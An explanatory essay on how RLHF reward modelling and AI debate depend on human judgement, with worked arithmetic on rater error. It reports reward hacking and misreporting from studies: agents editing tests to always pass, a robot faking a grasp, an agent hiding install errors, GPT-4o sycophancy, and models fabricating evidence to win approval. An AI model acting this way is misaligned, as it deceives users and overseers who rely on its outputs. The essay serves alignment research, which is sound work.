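# AI debate and reward modelling from human preferences: what each requires of human judgement

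## What each method asks a person to judge

Reward modelling from human preferences and AI debate both use human judgement to train an AI system when its makers cannot write down what they want as a formula. In reward modelling, people compare pairs of the system's outputs, and a second model learns from their choices to score any output. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a person, and training rewards the one the person declares the winner. The methods require different judgements, and each works only as well as people can make the judgement it requires.

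### Goals without a formula

Both methods belong to reinforcement learning, in which a model, called the policy, tries something, receives a number, called the reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that there is no such score for a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function that roughly captures what people want will often produce a robot that satisfies the function without doing what they want. Leike, Krueger and colleagues, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), attribute part of the difficulty to users understanding their own goals only implicitly. For example, users can recognise a badly scrambled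 egg but could not express that knowledge as an equation.

A reward function that a person writes by hand sometimes works, but less well than training on human choices. Researchers at OpenAI spent two hours writing a reward function to make a simulated robot do a backflip. It combined backward rotation, height and a few speeds, and the robot did flip. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a robot trained on about 900 human choices, which took one person less than an hour, flipped more elegantly.

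### Tasks people can do, tasks they can judge, and the rest

A year later, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate. The paper first sorts tasks by what a person can contribute. For some tasks, such as labelling an image or steering a robotic gripper until it picks up a block, people can demonstrate what to do and the model can copy them.

People can judge some other tasks that they can't perform. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip in a body whose joints work nothing like human ones, but anyone can watch an attempt and say whether it was a backflip. Preference comparisons suit tasks of this kind. Irving and colleagues compared the step from demonstrating to judging with the step from P to NP in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much work they take. P contains the problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains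 those for which it can at least check a proposed answer quickly.

In still harder tasks, a person cannot tell whether a finished answer is right, even with an explanation. The behaviour may be impossible to follow without help, or the answer may contain a flaw too subtle to notice. One could train a system to point out flaws as well as give answers, but a claimed flaw may also be hard to assess. If the objection is mistaken, someone has to show the person why, and that reply may itself be flawed. Irving and colleagues saw debate as the natural limit of this series. The agents keep making arguments and pointing out flaws in them until the person has enough information to decide.

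Early examples of tasks beyond human judgement were largely hypothetical, such as an agent working in computer security or one coordinating a large set of industrial robots. They are less so now. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the full output of an autonomous AI agent as very difficult even for an expert to judge directly. It also mentions that AI systems in slightly misconfigured training environments for software engineering often leave the problem unsolved and edit the test cases so that they always pass, which would win the approval of somebody who saw only the passing tests.

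These levels describe a task together with a judge. A layman in a hurry may be unable to evaluate a piece of software that an experienced engineer with a free afternoon could evaluate easily.

### "Which output is better?"

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy to score highly on a reward model learned from people's judgements. In the 2017 experiments, a person watched two clips of the robot or game, each one to two seconds long, and marked one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average. A reward model, fitted to these choices with a formula that converts differences in score into probabilities of being preferred, then scored everything the policy did, which made the method practical. For the backflip task, the person spent under an hour comparing clips while the policy went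 through about 70 hours of simulated practice, far more than anyone would have watched.

With language models, people compare pieces of text instead of clips. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual pipeline in three stages. The model first learns to imitate answers that people have written. People then compare pairs of the model's own answers, and a reward model learns from the comparisons. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, while a penalty keeps it from drifting too far from where it started. The pipeline moves from writing to comparing because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

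Liu and colleagues reproduce a comparison from a public dataset called PRISM that shows what a rater's choice can depend on. The question is who the president of South Africa is. One answer gives only the name Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and recommends checking a current source, since political positions change. The person preferred the second answer. A rater who follows the news can tell at a glance which name is correct. A rater who doesn't can judge only by manner, and might well choose the longer, more careful answer anyway. Here the more careful answer is also the correct one, so relying on either manner or knowledge leads to the right choice and the same recorded label. The label would not show which the rater had relied on even if the more careful-sounding answer were false.

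The 2017 announcement acknowledged that the algorithm performs only as well as the evaluator's intuition about which behaviour looks correct. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate*, the May 2018 public announcement of the debate proposal, gave this limitation as the reason to look for another method. It said that asking people during training which behaviours are safe and useful "requires humans to recognize good or bad behavior", but that in many situations the behaviour may be too complex for a person to understand, or the task itself may be hard to judge or demonstrate.

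OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* repeated the point in 2022, saying that a fundamental limitation of RLHF is its assumption that humans can evaluate accurately. It added that people were pretty good at this at the time, a claim that holds less well now. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes alignment methods that still depend on human feedback, applied to tasks that are growing past what people can evaluate.

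### "Which debater made the better case?"

In debate, two AI debaters see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A judge then reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. Irving and colleagues suggested telling the judge something like "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." OpenAI compared debate to expert witnesses arguing before a jury. The jurors could not have done the forensic work and might not spot a mistake in it, but they may be able to follow when another expert shows them the mistake.

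The proposal's example is the question of where to go on vacation. Alice, one of the debaters, answers Alaska. The judge has little basis for judging this, because Alaska may be fine but there may be a hundred better places. Bob, the other debater, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge now leans towards Bob and may even think the choice is obvious. Alice replies that the judge can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. The judge hadn't thought of that and now favours Alaska. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The judge didn't know about this service and goes back to favouring Bali.

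The exchange ends when one debater no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge's confidence is not enough to end it, since the judge felt sure twice along the way only because a fact was missing. The debaters follow a single line of objection and reply rather than laying out everything relevant, such as the beaches, the season, or how pleasant Alaska is in summer. A debater who abandons that line loses. For example, if Alice answered Bali by switching to Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali had been a sufficient reply to Alaska.

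The same two answers can be used as a preference comparison. The rater sees "Alaska" and "Bali" side by side and chooses Bali because it is warmer. This agrees with the outcome of the debate, but only because expedited passports are available. If they were not, the rater would still have chosen Bali, and the reward model would have learned to favour a trip that the person could not take. Nothing about the comparison prompts anyone to think of passports, whereas in the debate Alice has a reason to think of them, since she loses otherwise.

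The judge still has to decide whether two weeks is soon enough, and whether to believe Bob about the two weeks. To decide whether to believe him, the judge relies on Alice, who would be expected to object if the claim were false. So debate requires less knowledge of the subject, but the judge must weigh claims and counterclaims correctly and draw the right conclusion when an opponent doesn't challenge a claim. Whether people can do this was an open question from the start. OpenAI listed among the idea's limits that humans might be poor judges, either because even the simplest disputed fact is too hard for them or because they believe what they want to believe.

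### A way to train, and not only a way to answer

Irving and colleagues use the vacation example to illustrate a training method, not a product in which two systems argue and the user picks a winner. The judge's verdict serves as the reward, and the debaters learn by self-play, in which a model competes against copies of itself. If the scheme works, the model learns to open with answers that withstand attack, because other answers lose. After training, the debate can be dropped and the model can just state its answer. Debate and RLHF both produce a policy that responds to questions, but they differ in where its reward came from.

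A person can also use a debate to help decide a particular question, and many experiments have tested debate in that form. Their results show whether debates help judges, but give only indirect evidence about what happens to a model after thousands of rounds of being rewarded for winning. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) likewise distinguish their training runs at Google DeepMind from earlier studies that evaluated debates without using the outcomes for training.

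Debate can also use a reward model. No one could read every debate in a long training run, so Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict the judge's verdicts, just as the 2017 work had trained one to predict preferences, and letting it decide most debates. They expected this model to need less ability than the debaters because they assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

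### When no person gives the verdict

Much current training has no human at the point where the reward is assigned. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works like RLHF, except that an AI model supplies the judgements. *Constitutional AI* (2022), an early example, gave a language model the comparison task that crowdworkers had been doing, but only for harmlessness. It kept human labels for helpfulness and left the rest of the pipeline unchanged. An AI judge can also replace the separate reward model. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a judge model voted eight times on each solution to a mathematics problem, and the share of favourable votes was the reward.

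Using an AI judge and holding a debate are separate decisions. Kenton and colleagues gave the same weak AI judge only the proposed solution in one condition, and added an opponent's critique in the other. An AI judge saves labour, and Liu and colleagues note that results suggest it can match human feedback on summarisation and dialogue. But it still has to recognise good behaviour or the better argument, and its biases pass into the policy much as a person's would.

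When a program can test an answer, the test result can be the reward, and training needs neither preference comparisons nor debate. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a checking function. The function might compare a final number with an answer key, run a program against a set of tests, or pass a formal proof to proof-checking software.

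Automatic rewards still depend on human judgement about what counts as a right answer, but that judgement goes into the answer key, the tests and the formal statement before training begins. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such rewards and found many errors. A checker that compares text may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". In one audit they cite, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key. Proof-checking software can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

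The larger limit of automatic checking is its scope. Liu and colleagues regard it as a complement to RLHF, since a test of correctness doesn't measure helpfulness, safety or tone. Kenton and colleagues worked on mathematics so that they could measure whether answers were correct, but they kept the answer key out of the debate training. They remark that anyone who had such labels would simply use them. They intend debate for tasks without labels: summarising a very long document or the record of a coding agent's work, open-ended research, and decisions that trade one value against another.

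## How a reward model learns from human comparisons and inherits their errors

A reward model learns everything in people's comparisons, including their mistakes. Some of these mistakes do little harm, but training greatly amplifies others. We can distinguish the two kinds with fairly simple arithmetic.

### From choices to scores

Christiano and colleagues introduced the method in its present form in 2017. Others had already learned rewards from human preferences, but only on much simpler problems. In the 2017 system, the policy's training, the human comparisons and the fitting of the reward model all ran at the same time, so people could compare new behaviours as the policy learned them.

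In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. Their reward model was itself a language model, altered to output a single number instead of text.

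Both teams converted choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other. Only differences matter, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities.

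Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under this formula. If people compare A and B many times and choose A with frequency p, the best fit is r(A) − r(B) = ln(p/(1 − p)). In practice, people rarely compare the same pair many times, so the reward model has to generalise from similar pairs, but the frequencies still move its scores in the same direction.

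When the policy then trains against these scores, the quantity to maximise is the average score minus β times a measure of how far the policy has drifted from the starting model. That measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over the answers the policy now gives, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only for outputs like the ones people compared, and because without it the policy may collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, restate a known result about the policy that strikes the best balance:

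new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(r/β)

A small β means a weak penalty, so the score counts for more. Dividing this expression for answer A by the same expression for answer B, and putting in the Bradley-Terry fit, gives the odds of A against B after training:

new odds = starting odds × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

With β = 0.1, the exponent is 10. Real training only approximates this optimum, but it pushes the policy in the same direction. If raters choose a behaviour only slightly more often than not, the trained policy produces it far more often than it did before training.

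### Random error and systematic error

Suppose that before training, 90% of a model's answers to a prompt are sound and 10% seem right but contain a flaw. If raters wrongly choose the flawed answer in 30% of comparisons between the two kinds, the sound answer still scores higher, by ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The errors narrow the gap between the scores, and training still almost eliminates the flawed answers.

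If raters prefer a flawed answer to a sound one 60% of the time, the reward model learns to score the flawed answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Training a language model on that reward, with a KL penalty of weight β = 0.1, then multiplies the odds of a flawed answer by 1.5^(1/β) = 1.5^10, or about 58. If 10% of answers had the flaw before training, about 86.5% have it afterwards.

| Raters choose the flawed answer | Flawed answer's lead in score | Share of flawed answers after training (β = 0.1, from 10%) |
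| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | −0.85 | 0.002% |
| 45% | −0.20 | 1.5% |
| 50% | 0 | 10% |
| 55% | +0.20 | 45% |
| 60% | +0.41 | 86.5% |

The flaw's frequency changes steeply as the raters' error rate passes one half, and a stronger penalty makes that change more gradual. With β = 1, the raters who err 60% of the time would raise the flaw's frequency only from 10% to about 14%. But the raters who err 30% of the time would lower it only to 4.5%, because the penalty limits good changes as much as bad ones.

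Random error alone can't make raters wrong more than half the time. A rater who tosses a coin on 60% of pairs and judges the rest correctly is wrong on about 30% of all pairs, and one who tosses a coin on every pair is wrong on about half. Christiano and colleagues included this kind of error in their model by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people occasionally slip even when the difference is obvious. Raters who are wrong 60% of the time must be making a systematic error, such as favouring the flawed answer for its confident tone or its length.

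Collecting more comparisons helps against random error but makes systematic error worse, because the larger dataset gives a more exact estimate of the wrong preference. If judges choose the wrong answer 60% of the time, the sound answer has about a one-in-six chance of winning most of ten independent comparisons, and less than a 2% chance of winning most of a hundred.

Agreement between raters does not reveal the problem either. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high for such a complex task. If every comparison had one right answer and raters erred independently, they would agree this often if each were right about 84% of the time, but also if each were wrong about 84% of the time.

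The threshold is one half only when the two answers differ only in the flaw. A reward model combines everything it has learned about an answer into one score, so an undeserved bonus for style can outweigh the penalty for a flaw in substance. If the raters' bias toward long answers adds 0.5 to the score and a small factual error subtracts 0.3, a long answer with the error scores higher than a short one without it, even though the raters dislike the error whenever they notice it.

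### Overoptimisation

Even with faultless raters, a reward model only approximates their preferences because it learns from limited data, and a policy trained against it for long enough finds the places where it is wrong. Christiano and colleagues saw this when they collected all their comparisons at the beginning of training instead of throughout. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves.

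Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human labellers and defined its score as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer it scored higher in each pair as the better one. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, then trained policies against the smaller models. As policy training went on, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell, which they call overoptimisation.

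They also tested a simpler way of optimising, best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed d(a − bd), where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. On this curve the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. They chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested n up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning the curve was d(a − b log d), which also rises and then falls. Larger reward models and more comparisons allowed more improvement before the decline, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The drift penalty didn't improve the best gold score achievable at a given distance. Its effect resembled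 stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to the policy moving towards outputs unlike any in the comparisons. For example, longer answers may always have been better among the outputs that people compared. The reward model then learns to score longer answers higher, and the policy produces longer and longer answers, but past some length they are no longer better. Noise in the learned score doesn't explain the fall on its own. If the learned score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimisation would partly favour outputs whose noise happened to be high, but true quality would still rise, only more slowly than the learned score.

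Fresh comparisons of the policy's current outputs can correct a reward model that has departed from its raters in this way, but not one that faithfully reproduces its raters' mistakes. The 2022 experiments leave out the second problem because the gold model's labels were right by definition, so the rise and fall they measured occurred with a judge that never erred. Gao and colleagues name this omission as their main limitation, and mention labellers who choose options that only *appear* to match what they want.

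In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. They derived a gain that grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Letting the policy drift further than about log M adds no gain and risks overoptimisation. Taken at face value, the formula implies that going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only about 40%. In experiments over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard, the square root of the logarithm fitted the best gold scores well. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that gains grow slowly with more data.

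They also repeated the experiments with noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless ones, and found the same pattern with a slightly looser fit. This result is encouraging about random error. The simulated noise fell mostly on pairs with similar scores and favoured neither side. No human labelled anything in these experiments, and they did not test what happens when a third of labels are wrong in the same direction on the same kind of answer.

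### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It is simpler and takes less compute, but its derivation shows why removing the reward model doesn't remove the reward model's errors.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues start from the optimal policy under the drift penalty and solve for the reward. Up to a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt, the reward of an answer equals

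β × ln(new probability / starting probability)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the shared term cancels. This leaves a formula for people's choices that contains only the probabilities of the policy and the starting model. Training then adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is also how a reward model is fitted. The policy serves as its own reward model, hence the paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

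In the worked example, raters choose the flawed answer 60% of the time. To fit that frequency with β = 0.1, DPO has to multiply the odds of the flawed answer by 1.5^10, or about 58, the same factor as before. DPO changes how the policy reaches the optimum, but the optimum still depends on what people chose.

Overoptimisation also persists with DPO and two related methods. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used these methods to train models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset. For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Where the penalty was weak, the models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data. The smallest model, with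 1 billion parameters, deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest, with 6.9 billion, showed little or no decline under one of the methods. Because GPT-4 was the judge, the curves show divergence from its judgement rather than from a human's.

### Human labels, rubrics and AI judges

By 2026, the reward in post-training, the training that follows initial language learning, often comes from several sources at once. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) attributes this to the limits of single sources, since reward models built on preferences can be opaque and automatic checks don't apply everywhere. The paper cites recent technical reports, including DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's, as signs that large-scale training now combines written rubrics, AI models that generate assessments, and programmatic checks. This account is second-hand and gives no proportions.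 Kenton and colleagues say only that RLAIF has the potential to become a dominant approach for tasks without known answers.

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to turn a rubric into a reward. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. An AI judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for naming the warning signs, 3 for plain language, and −4 for a wrong dose. An answer that names the signs but isn't in plain language and gets the dose wrong earns (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125. If the judge misses the wrong dose, the same answer earns 0.625.

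The team, from ETH Zurich and the company Handshake AI, trained small models on medical, legal and financial questions with a range of AI judges. Cheap judges often did about as well as expensive ones. One came within one percentage point of the best available judge on average, and cost 98.8% less than the estimate for grading with frontier models. But training with very weak judges could leave a model worse than it was before. Three frontier models scored the trained policies, so the results depend on those models' judgement. Two human experts checked 50 of one frontier model's verdicts and found no errors. This is some reassurance, but errors shared by the cheap judges and the frontier models would hardly show up in the scores.

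With rubrics, people must instead decide which criteria matter and how much, or train a model to decide. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write the rubric and another to apply it, and rewards both when the verdict matches a recorded preference. *C2* (2026) adds a safeguard, in which the judging model first labels a rubric helpful or misleading and judges without it if it is labelled misleading. Its training data also start from binary preferences.

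*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics for long research reports, using a reward with three components. The first checks the format, and the second is an AI judge's assessment of the rubric's quality. The third depends on whether the rubric ranks the report that people preferred above the one they rejected, and only this component rests directly on human comparisons of reports. If people prefer a flawed report to a better one 60% of the time, the third component favours rubrics that rank the flawed report first.

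## Where people fail to recognise bad behaviour

Random rating errors do limited harm because training still moves towards the better answer. Errors do more damage when many raters favour the same kind of bad answer. This can happen because they cannot see the evidence that would expose the fault, cannot follow it in the time allowed, or simply like the worse answer more. It can also happen because training pushes the model towards outputs whose faults people miss.

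### Evidence the rater never sees

One task in the 2017 experiments was to make a simulated robot hand grasp an object. According to OpenAI, the policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators knew what grasping was, but they couldn't judge depth well enough from the picture. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to estimate.

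Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this kind of failure mathematically. In their model, the rater sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever behaviour seems better under that belief. Standard RLHF, given unlimited comparisons, then learns how good behaviour looks to the rater. If J is the true average value of a policy and J_obs its average value as the rater estimates it, then

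J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

where E⁺ is the average amount by which the rater overestimates the policy and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it.

Suppose RLHF selects a policy that looks better to the rater than the best policy but is actually worse. Its apparent return J_obs is higher and its true return J is lower, so the rater's overestimation minus underestimation, E⁺ − E⁻, must be higher. The rater must therefore overestimate it more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, underestimate it less, which they call overjustification, or both. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater, and it covers DPO as well as training with a separate reward model.

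Their example of deceptive inflation is an AI agent that installs software while the rater reads a log. The agent can add a short instruction to its command that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention a package, either the agent never tried to install it, or it tried, failed and hid the error. Suppose the rater values no attempt at 0, a visible failure at −1 and a hidden failure at −2. A rater who thinks there is a 30% chance that a log with no mention of the package hides a failure values that log at −0.6. The rater therefore prefers it to a log that shows the error, even though hiding the error is worse. The rater would prefer the log that shows the error only if they thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 50%.

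Too much suspicion also causes problems. In another example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log unless the agent switches on long, detailed messages that the rater would rather not read. A rater who doubts that the installation succeeded when the log shows nothing will reward the long messages, and the agent learns to produce them to prove that it did the work, which is called overjustification.

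How suspicious a rater should be depends on how often the current policy hides things, which changes during training. Lang and colleagues note that an ideal reasoner who knew the policy exactly would be right on average even without seeing everything, but real raters don't have that knowledge. If the developers knew what raters believed about the unseen part, they could correct for those beliefs. In a small test with simulated raters, this correction found the best policy in three of four cases where standard RLHF had failed. It failed in the fourth, where a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons can show how much the rater minds the suppression.

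These examples are deliberately tiny and have no human participants, so they show how the failure arises but not how common it is. The conditions for it do occur in ordinary use, though. Lang and colleagues point out that ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs-up without seeing the web pages the model used to write it.

### Flaws that take too long to find

Showing raters everything helps only if they have time to read it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judge a model's answers under time pressure. They hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and gave them questions about long passages. For each question, evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, using the passage and the model's argument for the answer it had chosen. The passages averaged about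 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, so finishing one in that time would have required reading more than 1,200 words a minute.

Even before any reinforcement learning, these evaluators were wrong 41% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Another ten evaluators, all computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience, had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it on their own test cases, but they were still wrong 31.3% of the time. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, whereas the benchmark has about 34 per problem, designed by people with no time limit.

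In specialist work, a bad answer can also look competent. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The examining committee observed that the most advanced models, notably GPT-4.1, sometimes wrote rulings that would look professionally drafted to a non-expert. Across all the models, factual correctness averaged 72%, but the accuracy of the legal reasoning was below 40%. Newer models may reason better, but a layperson comparing two such rulings would mostly be comparing their format and tone, which were already convincing when the reasoning was poor.

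### Answers that please

People also approve of bad answers that they are able to assess, because the answers flatter or agree with them. Researchers call a model's tendency to produce such answers sycophancy. Wen and colleagues cite an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), as evidence that people approve of flawed but sycophantic answers. They cite other work showing the same for assertive or long answers.

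The problem appeared in ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the product's main models, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model tried to please users by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. It also said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that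 it had no evidence of a broad effect. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Human judgement also failed at the next stage, when OpenAI decided whether to release the model. The model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, although none named sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the model, giving more weight to the users' positive response than to the testers' doubts. It later called this the wrong decision.

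OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment separating the effects of the different changes. The account does not show that reward learning always produces flattery, since OpenAI said another reward signal had been preventing it. Thumbs-up ratings also differ from hired raters' preference comparisons. A user who rates an answer is usually the person it flatters, while a contractor comparing answers to a stranger's question has less reason to enjoy the flattery.

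Other experiments have found that approval and misleading language can rise together. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after RLHF. Afterwards, more than 80% of responses received the evaluator's top rating, a 48% increase. On a benchmark of political questions, weasel words increased by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. Unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements) each increased by about 4%.

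One remedy is to ask for the rating later. In a human study for *RLHS* (2025), participants shopped with the help of an AI assistant, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction. They then received more information and rated their satisfaction again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. *RLHS* simulates this hindsight during training, so the reward depends on how things turned out. In tests outside the training setting, the resulting models outperformed both the original model and models trained with RLHF on every measure. The method requires an outcome that someone can observe or simulate, and such outcomes are easier to get for a purchase than for career advice.

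### Outputs that training makes harder to judge

So far the rater's weakness has been fixed in advance. Wen and colleagues asked whether training a model makes people worse at judging its outputs. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with reinforcement learning and had people evaluate outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

The researchers used three rewards. For the questions about passages, one reward model was trained on people's ratings of answers and arguments on the same kind of task, and a second on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human evaluations to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests. This imitated what raters do, and it predicted a human verdict almost as well as another human's verdict did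 (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.63).

After model training, evaluators approved more outputs, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. In all three settings, evaluators made errors more often and approved a larger share of the wrong outputs.

| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
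| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators put in as much time after training as before, using the full three minutes on the passages in both cases and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). But the outputs had changed. The untrained model often contradicted itself or gave irrelevant evidence when it defended a wrong answer, while the trained model argued consistently and was better at inventing evidence. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up quotations full of dollar figures, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

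The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but was laid out clearly enough for a person to find the mistake.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since made serious criticisms of these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the reward models for the passage task received only the question, the two answers and the argument. Without the passage, the reward models could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The policy received a drastically shortened passage, and GPT-4o judged that about 86% to 88% of the shortened passages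 no longer contained enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

They then reran the version with the general reward model. This time they used a newer policy model, let it reason step by step, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the newer model but again withheld the passage from the reward model and shortened it for the policy, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluations.

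Wen and colleagues replied in a longer version of the critique. They said that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They stood by their claim but accepted that people could debate how far such a failure counts as unintended.

The criticism doesn't undermine the finding that people approved more of the trained models' wrong answers. But the passage experiments can't show that ordinary RLHF produces such answers, because a policy that cannot find the truth, trained by a reward model that cannot check it, can learn little except how to sound right. The programming result is less vulnerable to the criticism. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues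 wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws accounted for most of the effect. Nobody has rerun the programming experiment with the flaws fixed. Chandna and colleagues also consider the general risk real, and say that systems trained on user feedback have already shown it in practice.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) also found that training can make outputs harder to check, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained models on grade-school mathematics with a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was correct. The models became accurate, but people with limited time found their solutions difficult to evaluate. This reward contained no human error to exploit. The solutions became hard to follow because nothing in the reward favoured clarity. Wen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they rewarded true correctness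 on the passage task. The model's explanations became less convincing, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure, but the evaluators were misled far less often than after training on the flawed rewards.

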